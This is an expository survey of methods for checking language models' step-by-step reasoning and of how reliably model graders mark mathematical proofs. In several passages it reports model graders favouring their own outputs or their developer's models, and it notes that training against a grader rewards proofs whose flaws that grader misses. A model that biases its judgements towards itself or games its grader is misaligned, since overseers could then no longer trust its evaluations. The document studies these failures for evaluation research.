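In step 1 of the solution, a careless misreading doubles the running time. In step 2, a physics error halves the energy, so the two errors cancel and the final answer is right. Final-answer scoring gives the solution full marks. A grader looking for the first wrong step stops at the misreading and misses the physics error.

The column headings come from Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey that sorts the field's many criteria into four.

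- Groundedness is whether a step agrees with the information in the question. Step 1 fails because the question says ten minutes.
- Validity is whether the inference or calculation is correct. Step 1 passes, since twenty minutes is indeed 1,200 seconds, but step 2 fails.
- Coherence is whether earlier steps supply what a step needs. If the model had left out step 4, the 95% in step 5 would come from nowhere. Step 5 would then be incoherent but still valid, because the figure follows from the question.
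- Utility is whether a step helps to reach the right answer. One way to measure it is to estimate the chance of getting there from that point, as in the last column.

By that measure, the step with the wrong physics is the most useful of the five, because it undoes the effect of the misreading. Rating the same step by utility and by validity can therefore give opposite results, which matters because some automatic graders are trained on one as a substitute for the other.

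### Human labels and trained scorers

The most direct method is to have people judge every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did this at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions to MATH problems. The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful.

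Labelling is expensive, so the team mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high rating from its best automatic scorer. Each of these had to contain at least one wrong step that the scorer had missed. Choosing solutions like this is an efficient way to improve a scorer, but it makes the dataset a poor guide to how often solutions with right answers contain wrong steps, because the labellers would seldom have seen anything like the lamp solution.

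Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model, a language model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. They multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution, so five steps rated at 95% each give 77%. To test the scorer, they generated many solutions to each problem, took the highest-scoring one, and checked its final answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the chosen solution had the right final answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on whether solutions had the right answer. The step labels helped, but because the test checked only final answers, choosing the lamp solution would count as a success.

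Later developers wanted to label steps without human labellers. Math-Shepherd, a step scorer, was trained on automatic labels that rate a step by how often a model continuing from it reaches the right answer. These labels measure how useful a step is for reaching the answer, so the wrong physics in step 2 would get a good rating.

### Errors behind right answers

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether graders can find wrong steps. They collected 3,400 solutions by 12 Qwen and Llama models to problems from four public benchmarks, and had another model divide each solution into steps of comparable size. A grader must name the first wrong step or say that there is none. Later steps don't count because it is debatable whether a step that follows an error is correct. Step 3 of the lamp solution, for instance, follows from two false statements but gives the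 right energy for the real running time.

People with doctoral-level training in mathematics produced the reference labels, with access to the official solutions. Three people marked each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth until three gave the same verdict. The team discarded solutions on which no three agreed, and lost about 30% of the solutions during annotation.

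For each set of problems, the team kept equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. The experts found errors in the steps of many solutions with right final answers.

| Problems | Solutions with the right answer | Of these, containing an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad-level) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
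| Omni-MATH (Olympiad-level) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The often-quoted 51.8% is therefore a share of only the 500 right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems that were kept. It combines results from several models that were already ordinary in 2024. Including the discarded solutions could have raised or lowered it. The rise with difficulty is more reliable than the exact figure because it appears in all the models that wrote the solutions.

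The figure also doesn't show that half of the right answers depended on an error, because the experts recorded only that a solution contained one, and some of those errors may have had no effect on the answer. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites this research as showing that up to half of models' correct answers "rest on erroneous steps".

Zheng and colleagues score graders by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the grader finds the faulty step and the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. A grader that gets 80% on the first and 40% on the second scores 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 53%. A grader that accepts every solution scores zero because it finds no faulty steps.

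Math-Shepherd averaged 31.5%, falling from 47.9% on the school problems to 23.8% on Omni-MATH. A scorer the team trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 56.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini, which had no special training for the task and was prompted to criticise each solution, reached 87.9%. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low F1 on the same benchmark for a scorer trained on automatic labels, and concludes that labels for individual steps remain particularly important for finding errors.

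### Comparison with a known derivation

If a tester knows the correct derivation in advance, a program can do much of the grading. In EngTrace, engineering experts wrote 150 code templates that generate problems with full solutions. The intermediate values in each solution serve as milestones. The program checks the final answer, looks for each milestone in the response, and recalculates any arithmetic the model shows. If it can't find a milestone, a model grader given the correct value decides whether the response reached it.

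For the lamp problem, the milestones might be 600 seconds, 36,000 joules, 95% and 34,200 joules. The faulty solution reaches all but the first, and its arithmetic is right. A sound solution that calculated 60 × 10 × 60 in one step would also skip the 600 seconds and could get the same score. Gull and colleagues therefore describe milestone coverage as a measure of how much of the reference route a model shows, not how soundly it reasons.

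The checks distinguish between models with nearly the same accuracy. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 99% on final answers, but the program flagged a displayed calculation in 0.6% of DeepSeek's right answers and 14.3% of Claude's. Experts confirmed 171 of the 189 flags they reviewed from across the models. However, Claude displays more calculations for the program to check, and the program flags any result that isn't correctly rounded, so the difference may have little to do with engineering.

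The more serious gap is in detecting misstated principles. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules, much like the one in step 2 of the lamp solution, in solutions with right answers. The program's checks flagged none of them because all the numbers were right. Four model graders did only slightly better, labelling at most about a third as errors. In a separate set of responses that experts had marked step by step, the arithmetic check and a model grader together found only 36% of the flawed steps in responses with correct answers.

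### Panels of models

Several graders may find errors that a single grader misses. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a panel of models read the same solution independently. Each model listed the defects it found, with the step number, a severity rating and a quotation as evidence. Then either one model consolidated the lists, or the panel debated them under a moderator that saw the discussion but not the solution.

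A panel member objected to a claim in one olympiad solution that every root of $r^k + r^{k-1} + \dots + r - k = 0$ other than 1 has an absolute value below 1. For $k = 2$ the left side factors into $(r - 1)(r + 2)$, so −2 is a root and the claim is false. The rest of the argument depended on that claim. A reader can check an objection this specific in a few seconds, which is an advantage over a score alone.

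Hard2Verify is a set of 200 competition solutions with human labels on every step. On this set, the team used a score that balances the share of wrong steps found against the share of correct steps accepted.

| Grader | Score | Cost for 200 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single copy of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 73.7 | \$79.13 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, after debate | 82.3 | \$12.35 |
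| GPT-5.4 alone | 83.9 | |

A cheap panel of models beat three of the four frontier models tested, but GPT-5.4 alone did slightly better than the panel. Most of the gain comes from pooling the panel's findings. Combining every member's list did better than debate in two of six panels, but majority voting did badly in all six because the models seldom flagged exactly the same step.

About one in five of the steps that the mixed panels flagged had no error. The test also scored only the location of errors, so a panel could get credit for flagging the right step for a bad reason. Pooling helps little when most members miss the same kind of error, as they may when a solution misstates a rule but gets the numbers right.

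### Proofs in a language that a program can check

A formal language removes the need for a grader's judgement. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses a notation for logic simple enough to explain in the prompt. Each step names a rule and the statements it applies to. For example, a model may derive "F" from "B" and "if B then F". The checker rejects any step that uses anything other than a premise, a current assumption or an earlier result.

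This notation has no arithmetic, but a richer one such as Lean could express the lamp problem. The premises would include the ten-minute running time and the rule that energy is power times time. Neither the twenty minutes nor the half would follow from the premises, so the checker would reject both errors. Someone would first have to write down the physics, which is easy for a lamp but much harder for most questions outside mathematics.

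A strict checker also rejects proofs for trivial reasons. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a correct plan and then failed near the start of the formal proof. It read "p and q and r" as "(p and q) and r", when the prompt specified "p and (q and r)", so a rule for taking the first part gave "p" instead of "p and q". Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a second checker that repairs slips of notation and ignores minor misuse of rules, but stops at the first real logical error. The table shows how often some of the 24 models they tested proved statements from a set of 400 fairly easy ones.

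| Model | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 21% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

The models in the middle gain most, because they often find the right argument but can't write it down correctly. GPT-4o gains little because it rarely finds the argument. If only the strict checker were used, Gemini 2.5 Pro would look much closer to the weaker models than it is. However, Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge that failing to follow the notation could itself count as a weakness in reasoning, since the notation takes only a few pages to explain and the prompt includes examples.

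The same problem arises when a program translates ordinary proofs into a formal language. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a scorer trained on step labels that come from Lean. In one example, a step correctly uses the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but it is labeled wrong because the translation names the library's version of the fact in a form that Lean doesn't accept. The scorer also tends to flag steps earlier than the ProcessBench experts did. Its labels mark the first unjustified step, while the experts ignored a missing justification unless it affected the solution's validity, so the two can disagree about the first wrong step even when they agree about the mathematics. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference in standards explains most of the scorer's shortfall on ProcessBench, but doesn't test this.

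### Why counting errors misleads

Ranking models by their number of wrong steps works badly for reasoning traces, in which models try things out, correct mistakes and start again. Suppose a model begins the lamp problem with the false rule from step 2, then uses the fact that one watt for one second is one joule to remove the factor of one half, and finishes correctly. Its trace contains an error, but also shows that the model can check a rule against the meaning of the units.

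Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, measured how often errors in reasoning affect the final answer. Models divided 1,260 traces into small steps and linked each step to the earlier ones it draws on. Another model judged whether each reasoning step was correct in the traces for competition mathematics and graduate science questions. The links then show whether the final answer draws on an incorrect step. The results cover three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b.

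| What happened to the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| It never fed into the final answer | 79.6% |
| It fed into a right answer | 6.0% |
| It fed into a wrong answer | 14.4% |

Later steps often don't use an error because the model backtracks and abandons that line of work. Models also correct themselves within a few steps, and they made about 19 of these local checks per trace. When a model explicitly replaced an earlier statement, the share of correct statements rose from 64% to 84%. Some false statements are deliberate, as in a proof by contradiction, which starts by assuming the opposite of the claim being proved.

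The lamp solution belongs in the 6.0%, the category of most interest to someone looking for right answers with bad reasons. A raw count would obscure it among more than 13 times as many unused errors. The exact shares are less certain, because models drew the links and judged the steps, and people only partly checked their work. The links also describe how parts of the text connect, which may differ from how the model computed its answer.

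Wang and colleagues' panel results should be read with the same caution. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a panel flagged an average of 0.99 defects in traces by Nemotron 3 Super that ended in the right answer and 4.86 in those that ended in a wrong one. It rated an average of 0.17 defects fatal in the first group and 2.31 in the second. The counts clearly reflect a real difference between the groups. But an average of 0.99 doesn't mean that a typical right answer rests on a mistake, since the model may have abandoned or corrected the flagged step. Some of the flags are probably false, too. About 40% of the steps in Hard2Verify are wrong, while these traces average over 150 steps, most of them presumably sound, so the panel has far more chances to flag a sound step by mistake.

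### Slips and misunderstandings

Finding the first wrong step in a solution doesn't show whether the model lacks the method. In EngTrace, three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models and classified the mistakes. Calculation slips were the most common mistake for every model and the majority for three. The fourth, gpt-oss-20b, had the most conceptual errors of the four, such as a wrong formula or setup. These were rarer on easy problems than on harder ones.

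An experiment by Gull and colleagues supports this reading. They gave three models the governing equations along with the problem, which shouldn't help much if a model already knows them. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini stayed within 5 points of their earlier scores. gpt-oss-20b's score rose by about 7 points, partly because fewer of its responses ran out of space. Testers could extend this method by supplying one missing piece at a time and seeing which one fixes the solution.

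Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write a proof containing a bad inference but reject the same inference when given it alone. Such a model seems to have learned the relevant rule but failed to apply it in a longer argument. A model that also accepts the inference alone is more likely to have learned the rule incorrectly.

A model could recite the standard solution to the lamp problem, as with the question about heat, light and sound, so even perfect step grades would be weak evidence of understanding. Abstract formulas in an unfamiliar notation are better in this respect because the model has little to recite.

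The hidden errors that motivate step-level grading may be getting rarer in the strongest models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that models do better when they only have to say whether a proof is correct than when they must also justify the verdict. They find that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks in the best and largest models, whereas earlier research had found that it grew with model size. They attribute the shrinking gap to less reliance on superficial patterns. It could also partly reflect easy tasks, since the gap has to shrink on any task where a model's reasoning is nearly perfect. But results on harder problems also suggest that the gap is shrinking. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite a 2025 analysis of problems shortlisted for the IMO, in which only 12.5% of o1's right answers came with a fully correct solution. By the following year, the best models were earning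 almost full marks for their USAMO proofs.

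## Language models as markers of mathematical proofs

Experts can mark a few dozen olympiad proofs, but developers generate thousands when they train and compare models. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues recruited 48 experts to mark about 1,300 university-level proofs. The marking took more than 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. At the 2026 IMO, the Nemotron system began each problem with 384 attempts, which would take one person about 290 hours to mark at that rate.

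Research-level proofs take even longer to grade. According to Scientific American, reviewing a typical new proof takes half a year or more. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians in many fields, paid expert graders and brought them to Harvard for two days of intensive review. Lauren Williams, one of the mathematicians behind the project, calls grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

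Many researchers therefore use model graders. All graders receive the problem and the proof, and some also receive a reference solution and a marking scheme. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, call the first setting Blind and the second Full. With the marking scheme for Problem 1 of USAMO 2025, a grader can look for the formula for each digit and award one point for it. Without the scheme, it has to work out what a proof needs and how much each part is worth. Even with a reference solution, grading a proof is harder than matching a final answer to a key, because a valid proof can take a different route.

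### Measuring agreement between markers

A grader that gives 6 when an expert gives 7 has made a much smaller mistake than one that gives 0. Quadratic weighted kappa takes this into account. It also corrects for chance agreement, as Scott's pi does, but calculates it from each marker's own distribution of marks instead of an average of the two:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

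$O_{ij}$ is the number of proofs to which the first marker gives $i$ and the second gives $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if each marker's marks were shuffled randomly among the proofs. $N$ is the number of possible marks, which is 8 on a scale from 0 to 7. Since $(N-1)^2$ cancels, kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the markers to the average squared difference under random pairing.

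Here are invented marks for four proofs.

| | Expert | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Proof 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Proof 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Proof 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Average squared difference from the expert | | 4 | 4 |
| The same under random pairing | | 11 | 7 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The 16 possible pairings of the expert's marks with grader A's have an average squared difference of 11, so kappa is 1 − 4/11, or 0.64. Grader B agrees with the expert on three of the four proofs but gets a lower kappa because of one large error.

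Pearson correlation measures only how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line. If one grader gives every proof two points more than another, their marks still correlate perfectly, so a high correlation doesn't rule out leniency.

### Evidence in favour of model graders

Luong and colleagues built ProofAutoGrader by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. They compared its average mark for each of 14 models with the experts' average. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems of IMO-ProofBench and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 systems that Google developed internally, it was 0.87.

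These figures are weak evidence of how accurately a model grades a single proof. Averaging over 30 problems smooths out random errors, so if a grader is typically off by 2 points on each proof and its errors are independent, its average is off by only about 2/√30, or 0.4 points. Luong and colleagues also built IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-marked solutions, to test graders on one proof at a time. The grader sees only the problem and the solution, and must label the solution correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The four categories are roughly equal in size, so random guessing would score about 25%. The best model, o3, scored 54.0%. Luong and colleagues attribute the contrast with ProofAutoGrader's results to averaging and to the missing reference material.

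In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) measured how much the reference material helps a model mark proofs. Five experts marked 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had written for 145 competition problems. The table shows how close o3's marks came to the experts' marks.

| What o3 received besides the problem and proof | Average error (points out of 7) | Within one point | Average overmarking |
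|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 49.5% | 0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | 0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |

When more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Ma and colleagues' final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents and takes the median of five runs, which reduces the average error to 0.93 points. They also used it to choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The experts' marks for the proofs it chose averaged 4.14 points. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62, and choosing with a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48.

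ProofGrader's accuracy depends partly on using the same marking scheme as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme, its marks moved further from the experts'. Without any reference material, o3 overmarked proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7. Errors on weak proofs are the most damaging kind when testing for pattern matching, because the test is meant to catch weak proofs that look convincing.

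The mathematicians who run MathArena have used model graders with some success but have not relied on them alone. When Dekoninck and colleagues reviewed a model jury's marks for USAMO 2026, they relied on the jury most for the two geometry problems, where any fault it missed could have gone unnoticed. Their current benchmarks do not require judging ordinary written proofs. In BrokenArXiv, the grader only has to decide what a response claims. It agreed with a person on 95 of 100 responses, and the person was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

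### Flawed proofs that pass

Petrov and colleagues had three models re-mark the USAMO 2025 proofs. Each grader received the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked proof. The table shows the total, out of 42, that each marker gave to five of the models.

| Marker | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QwQ | o1-pro | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12.6 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
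| o4-mini | 12.0 | 13.8 | 7.1 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| o3-mini | 18.4 | 19.6 | 23.8 | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.2 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 17.1 |

o3-mini gave itself about 22 times as many points as the experts did. It also got the ranking badly wrong, with QwQ in first place. Petrov and colleagues suggest that QwQ's simpler attempts were easier for the grader to follow. o4-mini came closer to the experts overall but favoured OpenAI's models. It put o1-pro slightly above DeepSeek-R1, although the experts gave o1-pro about a tenth as many points. All three graders had the full reference material, which evidently cannot make up for a weak grader.

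More recent graders have the same fault to a lesser degree. Gonzalez and colleagues had seven models mark proofs of 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate problems. Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows how often three of the models disagreed with the experts.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Share of flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
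| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is close to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancel. It passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs, which adds 12.8 percentage points to its pass rate, and failed 12.3% of the sound ones, which subtracts 8.3. A similar pass rate therefore doesn't mean a grader passes the same proofs as the experts.

A lenient grader makes proofs a weaker test of understanding. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model understands the mathematics and a 50% chance that it only imitates proofs. If an expert grader passes 90% of proofs from a model that understands and 10% from one that imitates, a pass raises the probability of understanding to 90%. If a model grader also passes 90% of the first group but 38% of the second, a pass raises it to only about 70%.

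Gonzalez and colleagues found that graders are most generous in combinatorics and sometimes too strict in complex analysis, where experts accept standard steps without a full derivation. A second rubric, which penalised using advanced theorems without proof, hardly changed how closely GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts. They conclude that more detailed instructions have little effect. This doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues, because they compared a marking scheme with no scheme, while Gonzalez and colleagues compared two rubrics.

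Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, looked at how graders accept flawed proofs. In one case, gpt-oss-120b copied an invalid combination of inequalities into its own reasoning and approved it. In another, it supplied a missing argument itself and gave the proof credit for it. Filling in missing arguments is useful when a model is solving a problem but harmful when it is marking someone else's solution.

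With a strict prompt that demanded a step-by-step check, the graders accepted hardly any flawed proofs but rejected many sound ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected) fell by 27.3 points. A better prompt used the model's tendency to fill gaps by telling it to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. Combining 12 verdicts from eight prompts improved small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points.

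### Students' answers and planted errors

Most tests of model graders use solutions that other models wrote. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students and had models write another 224 answers to the same 14 problems. Experts marked both sets in the same way, and the model graders received a reference solution with a mark for each step. The table shows how often the model graders were off by two points or more.

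| Grader | Answers by models | Answers by students |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

A second person re-marked 50 of the students' answers and was never off by that much. Gemini 3 Pro's mean squared error was 2.96 on the students' answers and 1.24 on the models' answers. The second person's was 0.18.

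Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers where Gemini's marks differed most from the experts'. In 26, the main problem was how Gemini penalised errors, and it often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. Rewriting the answers in a different style did not close the gap in marking between student and model answers, so wording alone doesn't explain it. The students' mistakes were more varied than the models', and their next steps were harder for a language model to predict. This suggests that graders rely partly on familiarity with how models go wrong. Part of the gap could also come from the mix of answers, since a set with more perfect or hopeless answers is easier to mark.

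Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. They chose a target mark for each new version and damaged the parts of the proof that earned the points they wanted to remove. Some changes were subtle, such as imprecise notation or a lemma applied without justification. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions and agreed with a kappa of 0.76.

None of the 14 models tested on these solutions reached a kappa of 0.70, a common threshold for automated scoring in education, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best kappa was 0.53. Ospanov and colleagues also tried using prompts from earlier research, taking the most common of 16 marks, and applying their own method, MABGrader. In MABGrader, a model argues for each mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judges how fair the arguments are, judging those for promising marks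 more often.

| Grader | MathArena's prompt | ProofAutoGrader's prompt | ProofGrader's prompt | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

With only 48 solutions, the difference between 0.66 and the experts' 0.76 could be partly due to chance, but most of the other scores are far lower. The choice of model matters more than the prompt, as Ma and colleagues also found. With the three existing prompts, DeepSeek V4 Flash marked slightly too strictly. Gemini and Qwen gave between one and two points too many on average, and Kimi gave slightly more than two too many.

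### Right answers with trivial flaws

A grader can mark a solution without following its reasoning if it solves the problem itself and compares answers. This method would fail on the lamp solution in which a misread time and a wrong formula cancel out. The grader would calculate 34,200 joules, find the same number at the end of the solution and give full marks.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, designed a dataset called VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning") to expose this habit. They took problems and correct solutions mainly from GSM8K and MATH, introduced one of four flaws into each solution while keeping the answer, and checked the results by hand. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, so he has 20 trucks. The table shows what each flaw could look like in this problem.

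| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing premise | The question doesn't give the total, but the solution uses 60 |
| Shuffled reasoning | "So there are 20 trucks" comes before the equation that gives 20 |
| Missing reasoning | The solution leaves out the step that combines the cars and trucks into one equation |
| Circular reasoning | There must be 20 trucks because 20 is the number that fits |

Nine reasoning models solved the original problems and marked solutions on a scale from 0 to 3. Sun and colleagues told the models to deduct marks for such flaws and gave them six marked examples. They counted a mark as correct if it was 3 for a sound solution or less than 3 for a flawed one. They gave the same kinds of task to 195 American adults, each of whom solved three problems and marked nine solutions.

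| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Marking a sound solution with a right answer | 83.1% | 90.5% or more |
| Marking a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
| Marking a flawed solution with a right answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

People were only about 6 percentage points worse at marking the VAIR solutions than at solving problems. GPT-5 solved nearly all the problems but got 51.6% of the VAIR verdicts right, and the older o1 got 25.2%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 83.4%, better than the people but well below its success rate at solving problems. Scorers trained to judge individual steps failed in similar ways.

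The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the people marked only school word problems from GSM8K, while the models also marked harder problems from MATH, on which they did worse. Whether some of the flaws count as errors also depends on the marker's standards. Many teachers would give full marks to a school solution that skips an obvious step, and people's verdicts on missing steps were close to chance. Models mostly noticed circular reasoning but had more trouble with shuffled or missing steps. A low VAIR score therefore partly reflects a looser standard for a complete solution, although the instructions told the models which standard to apply.

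Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in three ways, first by having a model classify the graders' reasoning traces, or summaries of them. Graders often solved the problem themselves, then overlooked the flaw or made up a justification for it. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution of the toy vehicle problem that cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". It treated the jargon as unnecessary but harmless, and credited the solution with an equation it didn't contain. This example is less clear than it looks, because the solution does include a check that 20 and its double add up to 60, though it doesn't derive the answer. The classifications are also rough, agreeing with human ones only 74% of the time.

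Traces may not reflect how a model reached its verdict, so Sun and colleagues also examined the internal activations of four open models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate sound solutions from flawed ones that the model had correctly rejected. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe was right about 89% of the time on new examples of these two kinds, but it did worse than chance on flawed solutions that had fooled the model. As the model evaluated one of these solutions in writing, the probe's estimate of the probability that it was sound rose from about 50% to over 80%. Much of the error therefore seems to arise during the evaluation.

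Finally, they tested whether the correct final answer causes the mistaken verdicts. They added 1 to the final answer of solutions that had fooled a model and left the flawed reasoning unchanged. They then recorded the model's activations at the altered answer and inserted them while the model was marking the original solution. This reversed the verdict in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

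The reversals show that the answer strongly affects the verdict, but any competent marker would also reject a solution whose answer had become wrong. The models' written evaluations are more telling, because after the intervention they identified and penalised the original flaw much more often. A right answer seems to make models overlook flaws that they can otherwise find. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on final answers causes this, but did not test it.

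The bias could matter even more for proofs. When a problem gives the statement to be proved, a failed attempt can end with the right conclusion as easily as a sound one. VAIR doesn't test this directly, since its problems have short answers.

### Why the results differ

The studies tested graders on different material.

| Study | Who wrote the solutions | How the errors arose | What the grader received |
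|---|---|---|---|
| ProofAutoGrader | Models | In failed attempts | Reference solution and guidelines |
| ProofGrader | Models | In failed attempts | Reference solution and marking scheme |
| QEDBench | Models | In failed attempts | Rubric |
| RealMath-Eval | Students and models | In failed attempts | Reference solution and marks for each step |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Experts | Planted in correct proofs | Both documents or neither |
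| VAIR | Mostly people, then altered | Planted in correct solutions | Marked examples only |

The origin of the errors probably explains much of the difference in scores. A model that can't solve an olympiad problem often takes a hopeless approach, and a grader with a marking scheme can see that none of the required steps are there. A planted error, however, is in a proof that is otherwise correct and follows the expected route. Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader sometimes rewarded proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme even though their central claims were false. Planting errors produces many such proofs. But Ospanov and colleagues used ProofGrader's prompt with models other than o3, so the lower scores they reported can't be attributed to planted errors alone.

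RealMath-Eval isolates the effect of authorship better because it kept the problems, marking schemes and graders the same. Which model wrote a proof can also affect how accurately it is graded. In Ma and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.4 points too high on average, while its scores for o3's proofs were almost exactly right on average. Gonzalez and colleagues found that graders hardly favoured proofs from their own model family, so this bias varies between graders and has to be measured for each one.

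Planted errors are a harder test than most graders face in ordinary use, but they are closer to the errors that a tester worried about pattern matching needs to detect. A model that has learned the form of a proof may produce all the expected parts with one essential step missing or false. Good agreement on ordinary failed attempts doesn't show that a grader would notice such a flaw.

### What to check before trusting a grader

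An evaluator should have at least two experts mark a sample of the same kind of proofs that the grader will see, because a grader that does well on olympiad proofs written by models may do much worse on students' homework. The experts' agreement with each other is a realistic target for the grader's agreement with them. The evaluator should compare the grader's marks with the experts' on individual proofs as well as on average, and report errors on sound and flawed proofs separately.

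A grader's passes are also less reliable when fewer of the proofs are sound. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rates in QEDBench imply that it accepted about 91% of sound proofs and 38% of flawed ones. When experts would pass 68% of the proofs, 83% of its passes are correct. With the same acceptance rates, only 11% of its passes would be correct if it marked proofs by a weak model and experts would pass 5% of them. This helps explain why lenient graders inflated the USAMO 2025 scores so much, since almost every proof there failed.

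Evaluators can detect some problems without many expert hours. They can insert errors at known places in a few correct proofs and check whether the grader identifies them, not just whether it lowers the mark. Running the grader several times with differently worded instructions shows how stable its marks are, and adding a grader from another company can reveal favouritism. None of these checks replaces expert marks on real attempts, because several graders can miss the same error every time.

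Developers who train a model to earn high marks from a grader need experts to mark a new sample of its proofs afterwards. Training rewards proofs whose flaws the grader overlooks, so the trained model's proofs may contain more of those flaws than the sample on which the developers first tested the grader.

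## Grid puzzles in which the solver must state the rule

Proofs are hard to mark partly because they are long. In a grid puzzle, the solver can state its reasoning as a rule of one or two sentences, and a person can compare that rule with the one the designer intended. A program checks the answer separately, so researchers can count how often a right answer comes with the wrong rule.

These puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only basic ideas about objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

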